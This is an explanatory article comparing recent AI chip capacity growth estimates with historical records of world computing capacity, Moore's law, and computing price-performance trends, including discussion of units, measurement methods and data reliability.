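# The growth of AI computing capacity compared with the historical growth of the world's computing capacity

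## What is being compared and how growth is measured

Computing capacity is the number of operations per second that a set of machines could perform if all ran at full speed. For AI, the relevant machines are accelerators, which are chips that companies build or sell mainly to run neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The research group Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, and that the capacity of newly sold AI chips has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024.

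Older records show much slower growth. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López inventoried the world's general-purpose computers, from pocket calculators to supercomputers, and first published a growth rate of 58% a year for 1986 to 2007. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of roughly 41% a year. These rates make the AI figures look exceptional, but the four numbers measure different things, in different units and over different periods.

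### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor is the number that multiplies a quantity over one year, so growth of 58% is a factor of 1.58, and a factor of 2.5 is growth of 150%. At a constant factor g, a quantity stands at g^t times its starting level after t years. The doubling time is the t for which g^t equals 2, which is ln 2 / ln g in years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

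doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

For a factor of 2.5 this gives 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.41 | 24 months | 32 |
| General-purpose computers, 1986–2007 | 1.58 | 18 months | 97 |
| New AI chip capacity, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 9,500 |
| Total AI chip capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months | 153,000 |

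A stock growing 2.5-fold a year grows by the same factor in one year as the world's general-purpose computing capacity did in two, since 1.58 × 1.58 is almost exactly 2.5. The last two rows have similar annual growth factors, but after ten years they differ sixteenfold, so the choice of which AI estimate to extrapolate matters a good deal. The ten-year figures for AI are extrapolations, because the sales data behind those two rows go back only to 2022.

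Some writers extrapolate current growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, will keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which gives a 10,000-fold increase over a decade. Others use growth rates to argue that AI departs from the historical trend. In *The Great Divergence*, a post for the chip designer MediaTek, Chang puts the doubling time of AI compute demand at a few months and describes this as AI outpacing Moore's law.

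The same speed can also support a forecast that growth must soon slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases this forecast on construction times. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but a large data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and seeing whether it pays off, and that investors will want to see returns before they commit to the next step. On that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the current trend implies.

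Growth may also slow for financial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if the investments fail to earn revenue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect the length of task that AI agents can complete. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, the model has agents reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

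### Stock and additions

The AI compute stock is the combined capacity of all AI accelerators in existence at a given date. Additions are the capacity of the chips that makers sell or deliver in a period. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in the same unit and both grow quickly, but they can grow at different rates.

The growth rates of the stock and of annual additions converge if additions grow steadily for long enough. Suppose additions multiply by g every year and nobody scraps any chips. The stock is then this year's additions, plus 1/g of that amount from last year, plus 1/g² from the year before, and so on. The total is this year's additions times g/(g − 1). That multiplier is constant, so the stock also grows by a factor of g each year, and the share of it that is less than a year old is 1 − 1/g. If g is 2.5, that share is 60%, and chips from the last two years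 make up 84% of the stock. At the Moore's-law pace of doubling every two years, the shares would be 29% and 50%.

Epoch AI can leave retired chips in its count without distorting it much, because AI computing capacity is growing so fast that old chips make up little of the total. The same shortcut would distort a count of personal computers in the 1990s considerably more, since that stock grew more slowly and old machines made up a larger share of it.

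When the growth rate of additions changes, the growth rate of the stock follows with a delay. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster than additions partly because of the earlier surge. A slowdown would therefore appear in additions first.

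A chip that has been sold may also not be running yet. The same essay puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (the unit is explained below), but only about 16 million in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay lowers the amount of running capacity but does not change its growth rate. If the delay kept lengthening, for example because data centers were waiting for power, running capacity would grow more slowly even if sales did not slow.

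Training compute, often discussed alongside computing capacity, is the total number of operations used to train one model, so it measures an amount of work rather than a speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its growth for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For a while, developers can raise training compute faster than the world's capacity grows by training for longer or using a larger share of their chips, so it is a poor guide to how fast capacity is growing.

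### Capacity, use and peak speed

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) calculate the stock of capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each type by the performance of one device, then adding up the products. Capacity therefore grows through both more machines and faster machines, and the two growth factors multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Together, these give 2.56-fold growth a year (1.6 × 1.6), or a doubling every nine months.

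Moore's law covers at most the growth in performance per machine. Strictly, it describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. The world's computing capacity can grow faster than Moore's law simply because people keep buying more computers. If performance per machine rose by 41% a year and the number of machines by 12%, capacity would grow by 58%. So AI capacity outpacing Moore's law is weak evidence that its growth is exceptional.

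Capacity is also much larger than use, because most computers sit idle most of the time. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6–9% of the installed capacity of general-purpose computers over the two decades they studied. They weighted each type of machine by the hours its users reported spending with it, which still overstates the work done, because a computer rarely runs at full capacity while someone is using it. If the share in use had moved from one end of that range to the other over the 21 years, the annual growth factor would have been 1.55 or 1.61 instead of 1.58, so the gap between capacity and use has little effect on growth rates. It matters much more when comparing levels. Companies that pay tens of thousands of dollars for an accelerator probably keep it far busier than a household keeps a laptop, so a comparison of capacities is likely to understate AI's share of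 the computing actually done.

Even a busy chip runs below the peak speed on its manufacturer's specification sheet, because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's essay on lead times assumes, in an illustrative calculation, that H100 chips in a training run achieve 30% of their peak. Peak speed gives the right growth rate only if that fraction stays the same from one generation of chips to the next, and it does not always. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, the usual figures, which are based on peak speed, understate AI growth.

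### Instructions, FLOPs and number formats

The older and newer figures also count different operations. The Hilbert and López inventory uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory or comparing two values. The speed of AI chips is usually given in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

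MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate, because many instructions do no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern processor can perform many multiplications. In the second part of their article, Hilbert and López acknowledge that MIPS figures can favor some computer designs over others. They chose the unit because statistics in MIPS were widely available for the 1980s and 1990s, and they converted FLOP/s into MIPS where necessary, as for supercomputers. Their MIPS figures also come from a benchmark, a standard test program run on the machine, whereas AI capacity figures start from the chips' specification sheets.

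The kind of processor also matters. A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, has to run a long sequence of varied instructions quickly, and the next instruction often depends on the result of the last. Its designers use much of the chip's area for control circuits and fast memory that keep this sequence moving. Most of a GPU's area holds thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits graphics, where millions of pixels are computed in much the same way. It also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, because each entry of the result can be computed independently. A GPU can therefore do far more arithmetic than a CPU of the same size, but it loses most of this advantage on programs where each step has to wait for the previous one. Because GPU and CPU operations are not interchangeable, a total that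 adds them together needs some care.

Measured growth also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Neural networks still work well at lower precision, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less movement of data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. By that rule, going from 32 to 8 bits makes a chip's rated speed about four times as high. If someone compares an old chip's 32-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed, part of the growth they find comes from a change in what counts as an operation.

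Epoch AI holds the number format fixed when it compares chips. It counts capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Fixing the format keeps most of the gain from shrinking formats out of the trend, at least among chips that all handle 8-bit numbers, but it does not make the trend comparable with one in MIPS.

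### Exceptional or not, new or reallocated

Whether AI computing capacity has grown unusually fast by historical standards depends partly on what it should be compared with. One option is the capacity of all installed computers, but AI accelerators are a young technology, and young technologies tend to grow fast from a small base. Early mainframes, or each year's most powerful supercomputers, may be a fairer comparison. Long-run records of how much computing power a dollar bought also help separate growth due to better hardware from growth due to higher spending.

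Writers on AI usually date the start of the deep-learning era, in which large neural networks came to dominate the field, to about 2012, when a network trained on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The Hilbert and López inventory ends in 2007, and Epoch AI's current chip sales data begin in 2022, so any comparison of the two needs other evidence for the years between.

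The other question is how much of the growth is new and how much is reallocation, meaning growth in AI capacity that uses hardware, factory output, money or power that other computing would otherwise have had. AI capacity can grow much faster than the world total. If AI chips made up a tenth of the world's capacity and their capacity tripled in a year while all other capacity stayed constant, the total would rise by only 20%. The net gain would be smaller if the factory making those chips would otherwise have made processors for phones and laptops. Evidence of reallocation comes from data other than AI chip counts, namely the output of chip and memory factories, sales of ordinary servers, company spending and electricity use. Prices also help, since a shortage of memory for phones suggests that AI is competing for the same supply, but a price rise alone isn't enough to work out how many phones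 or laptops went unbuilt.

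## An inventory of the world's computers from 1986 to 2007

The best-known count of the world's computers covers the years 1986 to 2007. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), published in *Science*, estimated how much information people could store, transmit and compute with 60 kinds of technology, from books and vinyl records to supercomputers. The growth rate of 58% a year in that inventory applies only to general-purpose computers, meaning devices whose users decide what to compute with them. The six kinds are personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, videogame consoles, mobile phones (together with handheld organizers) and pocket calculators.

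Processors that do one job inside another device, such as the chip that draws the picture on a monitor, form a separate group of application-specific computers. Their combined capacity was larger than that of general-purpose computers and grew faster, but people quote it much less often.

### From device counts to a world total

In their later articles on method, Hilbert and López list more than 1,100 sources for the whole inventory, about 300 of them for computing. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012), a supporting appendix of some 300 pages, explains how the computing estimates multiply the number of devices by the performance per device. For example, a category with 100 million machines that average 60 MIPS contributes 6 billion MIPS to the world total. Much of the data on supercomputers came from the TOP500 list of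 the fastest machines. The speeds of personal and professional computers came from test results that Roy Longbottom and John McCallum had collected over many years.

An estimate of a category's average speed has to account for the ages of the machines in use, because people keep a computer for several years. Suppose people replace their PCs after four years, sales are flat, and each year's new models are 50% faster than the last. If this year's model runs at 100 MIPS, the three older ones run at about 67, 44 and 30 MIPS, and the average PC in use runs at about 60. Multiplying the number of PCs in use by the speed of the newest model would overstate their total capacity by two-thirds.

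Hilbert and López therefore adjust for the age mix of the stock. Pinto, Brockway and colleagues (2026), in *Long-run electricity consumption in computing*, built a similar series for 1975 to 2022 and give the formula for such an average. In words:

average performance = sum of (machines added in a year × performance of that year's machines) / machines in use

The sum includes every year whose machines are still in use. This adjustment affects the level of capacity more than its growth. If lifetimes stay constant and sales grow steadily, the average machine stays a fixed proportion behind the newest one, so both improve at the same rate. If people start keeping their computers longer, capacity grows more slowly for a while, even if new models keep improving as fast as before.

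Sales and performance records don't cover every category in every year, so Hilbert and López fill the gaps by interpolating smoothly between the years for which they have data. This has little effect on the average growth rate over two decades, but it makes the growth rate of any single year less certain, because a jump that happened in one year may be spread over several.

According to Pinto and colleagues, the performance data behind the inventory end in 2006, and the 2007 values come from extending a straight line. This method underestimates exponential growth. If speeds were rising by 50% a year, a line through the values for 2005 and 2006 would put 2007 about 11% too low, which would lower the calculated annual growth rate for 2000–2007 by two or three percentage points.

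Most of the published totals are for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Hilbert and López chose these four years because their storage and communication estimates depend on how tightly people compressed text, sound and video at the time, and data on compression were too scarce for a yearly series. The years also had some historical logic, since 1993 marked the start of the internet and mobile phone era and 2000 the height of the dot-com bubble. Four evenly spaced points give three periods of growth, which Hilbert and López considered the minimum for seeing whether a process is speeding up or slowing down. Estimates of computing capacity don't need a correction for compression, so they could also track its growth from year to year.

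Hilbert and López contrast counting devices with the method of Short, Bohn and Baru, who studied company servers by multiplying the money spent on them by the performance that a dollar bought. Hilbert and López see no theoretical reason to prefer either method. The choice depends on whether the available records are of machines or of spending.

### What a MIPS figure leaves out

The speeds in the inventory are scores on Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program from the 1980s. Hilbert and López considered SPEC, a more demanding set of tests, but its makers replaced the tests every few years, so SPEC scores from 1992 and 2006 measure different work. For graphics chips and supercomputers, they converted speeds from FLOP/s. The conversion for graphics chips greatly affects the world total because these chips came to dominate it.

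A MIPS figure also measures only hardware. Programmers kept finding faster methods for common tasks such as sorting and optimization, so one MIPS could do more in 2007 than in 1986. Hilbert and López note that doubling an algorithm's speed is equivalent to roughly a year and a half of hardware progress. They could not include such gains because nobody had collected statistics on which algorithms each kind of computer ran and how often. Their growth rates therefore understate the growth in what computers could accomplish. Estimates of AI chip capacity also leave out software progress, so the omission does not bias a comparison between the two in any obvious direction.

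### General-purpose computers

Hilbert and López estimate that the world's general-purpose computers could perform 300 million MIPS in 1986 and 6.4 trillion MIPS in 2007, about 21,000 times as much.

| | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (MIPS) | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| Annual growth over the previous seven years | – | 47% | 82% | 56% |

The growth rates in the table can be calculated from the totals. Between 1993 and 2000, for example, capacity grew by a factor of about 66, or 1.82 per year (the seventh root of 66).

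The year-by-year series has the same shape with a sharper peak. Growth was about 40% a year until the early 1990s, rose to 88% in 1998, and then fell to about 60%. In research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, Naik (2014) tentatively links the peak to the dot-com boom and the spread of computer ownership. That seems plausible, since capacity grows fastest when many people buy their first computer while new models are improving quickly. Even the 1998 growth factor of 1.88 was well below the recent figures for AI chips.

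The mix of devices providing this capacity also changed. In 1986, pocket calculators held 41% of all general-purpose capacity. Each was very slow, but they were numerous, and few homes had computers yet. By 2000, PCs held 86%. By 2007, the PC share had fallen to 66%, while videogame consoles held 25%, mobile phones and organizers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, supercomputers about 0.3%, and calculators about 0.03%.

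The computing capacity of the world's calculators grew roughly sixteenfold between 1986 and 2007, from about 120 million MIPS (41% of the world total) to about 1.9 billion MIPS (0.03%). Their share fell because the capacity of other devices grew much faster. The same could happen to any category, so a falling share is poor evidence that a type of computing is in decline.

Growth in computing capacity slowed after the dot-com years, and it would have slowed more without game consoles and phones. Between 2000 and 2007, PC capacity grew 50% a year, from about 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 4.2 × 10¹² MIPS, while the combined capacity of all other general-purpose machines grew about 77% a year. Consoles account for most of that difference. Microsoft's first Xbox, which went on sale in 2001, contained a 733-megahertz Pentium III, a type of processor that Intel also sold for PCs, so a household that bought one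 was in effect adding a second computer.

These shifts make the average rate for 1986–2007 hard to interpret as a steady trend. It combines a period when calculators were the largest category, a seven-year surge when nearly everyone got their first PC, and a period when PC growth had already slowed. The average rate was 47% for 1986–1993 and 82% for 1993–2000.

### Why both 58% and 61% appear

The 2011 article gives 58% a year for general-purpose computers and 83% for application-specific ones. A year later, Hilbert and López gave 61% and 86%. It would be natural to read the later numbers as a revision, especially since the 2012 article mentions that an updated appendix slightly changed some of the 2007 results. But the totals in the table above are those of 2011, and they already give 61%:

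(6.4 × 10¹² / 3.0 × 10⁸)^(1/21) = 1.61

The lower figures probably describe growth per person. The world's population rose from about 4.9 billion to 6.7 billion between 1986 and 2007, or 1.5% a year. General-purpose capacity per person rose from about 0.06 MIPS to about 955 MIPS, or 58% a year. Dividing by population also lowers the growth rate for application-specific computers from 86% to 83%. The inventory's figures for data storage differ in much the same way, with 23% a year in the 2011 article and 25% in the 2012 one.

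Both figures are correct, but 58% is the growth per person and 61% is the growth of the world total. When the University of Southern California, where Hilbert worked, announced the study, it presented 58% as the growth of worldwide computing capacity, without the restriction to general-purpose machines. Estimates of AI chip capacity are world totals, so 61% is the better figure to compare them with. The difference is small over a single year, but over ten years 61% growth multiplies capacity by 117, compared with 97 for 58%.

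By either measure, computing grew faster than the other technologies in the inventory. Hilbert and López estimated that two-way telecommunication grew 28% a year and the world's economic output grew 6%.

### Application-specific computers

The inventory covers three kinds of application-specific processor. Digital signal processors convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as CD players and modems. Microcontrollers are small control chips in products ranging from microwave ovens to cars. Graphics chips, or GPUs, produce the image on a screen. The inventory therefore counts a PC's main processor with the general-purpose computers and its graphics chip with the application-specific processors.

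Hilbert and López report the combined capacity of both groups in instructions per second (one MIPS is a million of these). The growth rates below and the shares for 1993 and 2000 are calculated from their totals.

| | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined capacity (instructions per second) | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.96 × 10²⁰ |
| Annual growth, combined | – | 63% | 87% | 95% |
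| Annual growth, application-specific only | – | 71% | 88% | 99% |
| General-purpose share | 41% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Over the full 21 years, combined capacity grew by 81% a year, compared with 61% for general-purpose computers alone. After 2000, growth in general-purpose capacity fell from 82% to 56% a year, while growth in application-specific capacity rose to nearly 100% a year. By 2007 application-specific chips made up so much of the total that the slowdown in PCs barely affected it. General-purpose growth peaked in the late 1990s, but growth in combined capacity was still accelerating when the data end.

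Graphics chips caused the acceleration. Microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. A graphics chip works on many numbers at once, so its designers can turn extra transistors into extra speed more directly than CPU designers can. Millions of people were also buying PCs with better graphics for games.

The application-specific half of the inventory is more relevant to AI than the general-purpose half, which people usually quote, because AI accelerators developed from graphics chips. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations unrelated to graphics. After that, "application-specific" no longer described those chips well. Comparing AI accelerators with the 61% for general-purpose machines leaves out the growth of graphics chips, and so makes the recent pace look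 like more of a break with the past than it was.

The application-specific figures are also much less reliable. Hilbert and López regard computing as the weakest of their three series, and they consider their list of general-purpose machines complete but their list of application-specific ones only a sample. They left out simple logic circuits and various other semiconductors, and they remark that a full list would in theory have to include every roulette wheel, since it generates random numbers. They mainly wanted to show that application-specific capacity was larger than general-purpose capacity and that the gap was widening. Three prominent types of chip were enough to show that, but they may not be enough to estimate a growth rate. Including the missing chips would raise the estimate of capacity, but it could raise or lower the growth rate, depending on whether those chips improved faster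 or more slowly than the ones in the sample.

The conversion of graphics chips from FLOP/s to MIPS is probably a bigger source of error. A constant conversion factor doesn't affect the growth rate of graphics chips alone, but it does affect their share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the inventory overstates their capacity tenfold, and that they made up nearly all application-specific capacity in 2007 and almost none in 1986. Correcting the error would reduce the 2007 total to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions per second, raise the general-purpose share from 3% to 25%, and lower combined growth since 1986 from 81% a year to 65%. No conversion between these units can be exact, so the 81% is less reliable than the 61% for general-purpose computers.

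Naik points out that people cannot repurpose most application-specific chips, so the existing ones are of little help for new tasks. The microcontroller in a washing machine, for example, will only ever run the washing machine. The 97% of capacity outside general-purpose computers in 2007 was therefore unavailable for other tasks, though graphics chips were a partial exception.

### Installed capacity and use

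These totals describe installed capacity, of which people used only 5.8% to 9.1% over the period. Weighting the machines by their hours of use changes both the total and the machines' ranking.

| General-purpose computers, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Videogame consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and organizers | 6% | 13% |
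| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Naik reverses the installed shares of supercomputers and calculators. That cannot be right, because machines with 0.03% of installed capacity would supply well under 1% of the capacity in use, not 4%, even if they ran day and night.

The gap between the two columns comes from hours of use. Hilbert and López assume that companies used their servers a third of the time. If servers held 3% of installed capacity and supplied 11% of the capacity in use, installed capacity as a whole must have been in use around 9% of the time in 2007, near the top of the range. By the same reasoning, people used the average PC for a little under two hours a day.

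Phones probably rank too high in the second column because the method counts every hour of use as an hour at full speed. A phone's processor is mostly idle even while the phone is in use, whereas a supercomputer is heavily loaded whenever it runs. Hilbert and López acknowledge this bias and say that they had no data on actual processor load. Naik cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate that people use only 0.1% to 1% of the capacity of their home computers. The two estimates are compatible if a PC's processor typically runs at between 1% and 14% of its capacity while the PC is in use.

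Supercomputers and servers were thus the busiest machines, although they held little of the installed capacity. Most of the capacity behind the 61% figure consisted of PCs and consoles that were idle for more than 22 hours a day. Moving work from these machines to servers, which many users share, can increase the amount of computing done without adding installed capacity.

### How the estimates compare with later work

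The most thorough outside check of the inventory appeared in 2026, when Pinto and colleagues estimated the computing done each year by desktops, laptops, servers, smartphones and supercomputers. Their estimate for 1986 was of the same order of magnitude as the inventory's, but their estimates for 1993, 2000 and 2007 were about ten times as high.

Most of the tenfold disagreement comes from assumptions about hours of use, not from the number of machines. The inventory treats every PC as a home computer. Pinto and colleagues count office PCs separately and assume that people use them eight hours a day, five days a week. They also assume that servers run around the clock, while Hilbert and López assumed eight hours a day. These two differences account for most of the gap in 1993 and 2000. The PC counts are similar throughout, and the only large discrepancy in device counts is for servers in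 1993, when Pinto and colleagues have 60% as many as the inventory. The comparison therefore gives little reason to revise the inventory's estimates of installed capacity for 1993 and 2000.

The 2007 figures are more doubtful. Hours of use explain only a factor of two, and the remaining factor of five comes from the speed of the machines. Hilbert and López used a single factor to convert other performance scores into MIPS, and they had to extrapolate the final year. Pinto and colleagues linked several benchmarks using machines that had scores on more than one of them. Part of the gap may be due to two-core processors, which spread through the PC market from about 2005. Dhrystone runs on one core at a time, so a conversion based on it could easily miss the second.

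If the higher speeds are right, growth did not slow after the dot-com boom. PCs and servers held 69% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, so making them five times as fast raises that year's total from 6.4 × 10¹² to about 2.4 × 10¹³ MIPS. With the earlier totals unchanged, growth from 2000 to 2007 would have been 88% a year instead of 56%, and growth from 1986 to 2007 would have been 71% a year instead of 61%. The fall in growth after 2000 therefore depends heavily on the speeds assumed for 2007, while the average over the whole period is less sensitive to them. This calculation assumes that the fivefold gap is accurate and applies equally to PCs and servers, so it shows how sensitive the result is and is not a new estimate.

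Pinto and colleagues did not include consoles, calculators or application-specific chips, so the 86% figure for application-specific computers and the growth of the combined total still depend on the original inventory alone.

Hilbert has since published updates on storage and telecommunication, but none on computing. People who needed a later figure extended the old rates. Naik used the 18-month doubling time to estimate that general-purpose capacity in 2014 was 15 to 50 times its 2007 level. Grace (2016), writing for the research project AI Impacts, was skeptical of extending the 61% and 86% rates, and thought this assumption was a large part of the reason Naik's estimate of the world's hardware was so high.

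## Moore's law and other records of performance and price

Moore's law, the usual standard of comparison for AI computing capacity, began as Gordon Moore's forecast of how many components a manufacturer could profitably put on one chip. Other researchers have tracked the speed, cost and electricity use of computers, and their growth rates differ from Moore's.

### What Moore claimed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that by 1975 it might be economical to put 65,000 components on a single chip. Adding components spreads the cost of making a chip but raises the chance that a defect ruins it, so at any time the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase, so the forecast started from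 about 64 components.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the doubling had continued. He divided the growth since 1959 among three causes. The annual factors below are the sixteenth roots of his totals.

| Source of growth | Multiple, 1959–1975 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 1.21 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 1.24 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 1.33 |
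| All three | about 65,000 | 2.00 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean designs that used less of the chip's area for insulation and wiring. The densest memory chip of 1975 was already close to the practical limit, and he thought this source could add at most another factor of four. He expected the other two sources to continue, which together give growth by a factor of 1.5 a year, or a doubling every 21 months. He suggested that the pace might settle at a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

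That forecast held up well. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* compares a 1971 logic chip with 2,300 transistors to the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million, an increase of 40% a year. Growth may have been steady because the industry was aiming for it. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on the law's fiftieth anniversary, Moore first made the prediction to encourage customers to design products around the most advanced chips, and it became self-fulfilling.

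### From transistors to speed

Many people now quote Moore's law as a doubling of speed every 18 months. *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey (2011), reproduces a magazine article describing it as the observation that "computer processing power doubles about every 18 months". Moore's 1975 paper does not contain the 18-month figure, which people usually trace to David House, an Intel executive who reasoned that chips would improve through faster transistors as well as more of them.

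| Reading of Moore's law | Doubling time | Annual growth | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (1965) | 12 months | 100% | 1,024 |
| Components per chip (1975) | 24 months | 41% | 32 |
| Processing power (popular version) | 18 months | 59% | 102 |

Even specialists sometimes mix different versions of Moore's law. A table in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists the law as a two-year doubling of FLOP/s, which combines the doubling time for transistor counts with the unit for speed. Koomey warned in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (2010) that transistor counts, benchmark scores and the speed of real software all follow different trends.

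### The cost of computing since the nineteenth century

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, gives the longest record of the cost of computing. Its unit is the speed of a person calculating by hand. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), gives a rule of thumb for that unit, which is the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 10 seconds and multiply them in two minutes, with 99% accuracy.

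Nordhaus had to link several measures, because no single test runs on both a mechanical calculator and a modern PC. For the oldest machines, he used the time they took to add and multiply. For early computers, he also used a formula that took account of memory, and for recent ones he used benchmark programs. He calculated cost from purchase price by assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, then adding operating costs.

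Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of that decline came after about 1944. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which people can easily misread. He puts the fall in cost after 1980 at 64% a year, but this means that a dollar bought 90% more computing each year (e^0.64 = 1.90), or that the price of a calculation fell by 47%. For 1945 to 1980 his figure of 37% means 45% more computing per dollar each year. His estimates by decade, converted in the same way, are:

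| Period | Annual growth in computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

Computing per dollar was therefore growing faster than 41% a year in the days of vacuum tubes, before anyone had made an integrated circuit.

Nordhaus checked whether errors had built up over the many links in his index by timing a 1.7-gigahertz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as hand calculation, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ in his index. Growth over shorter periods is less certain. For 1992 to 2002, a benchmark built from ordinary office programs showed computing per dollar rising 68% a year, while his index showed 86%. His sample also gives each machine the same weight regardless of how many were sold, and it shifts from mainframes to PCs over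 time. That shift may explain some of the contrast between slow growth in the decade after 1975 and fast growth in the decade after 1985.

### SPEC scores and the end of Dennard scaling

The SPEC benchmarks measure how quickly a computer completes a set of demanding programs, including a compiler, a chess program and simulations of fluids. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) shows these scores rising by more than 50% a year from the mid-1980s until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards. Its example of a hundredfold gain in ten years is equivalent to 58% a year. The Council preferred such scores to peak rates, which it described as a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". Estimates of AI chip capacity, however, use peak rates.

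Speed had grown faster than transistor counts because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many transistors fit on a chip. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, the voltage can fall by the same factor, and each transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. The power per transistor changes by

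1/1.4 × 1/1.4² × 1.4 ≈ 1/2

so the new chip uses no more power than the old one, even though it has twice as many transistors and each is 1.4 times as fast. In principle that allows 2.8 times as much switching. With a new generation every two years, this is 68% a year, compared with 41% for the transistor count alone. SPEC scores grew at a rate between the two.

The voltage could not keep falling, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives no power saving per transistor (1/1.4 × 1.4 = 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast uses twice the power. Chips already produced about as much heat as affordable cooling could remove. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only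 when a program can divide its work among them.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extend the record to 2022 and date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004. They distinguish the time a computer needs for one task from its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Single-task speed improved more slowly after 2005, while throughput kept improving at nearly its old pace until about 2015. The following annual growth rates in performance per dollar combine these performance measures with chip prices and are converted from the paper's logarithmic rates.

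| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four SPEC scores | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| CPUs, throughput on integer programs | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic (from 2006) | – | 39% | 21% |

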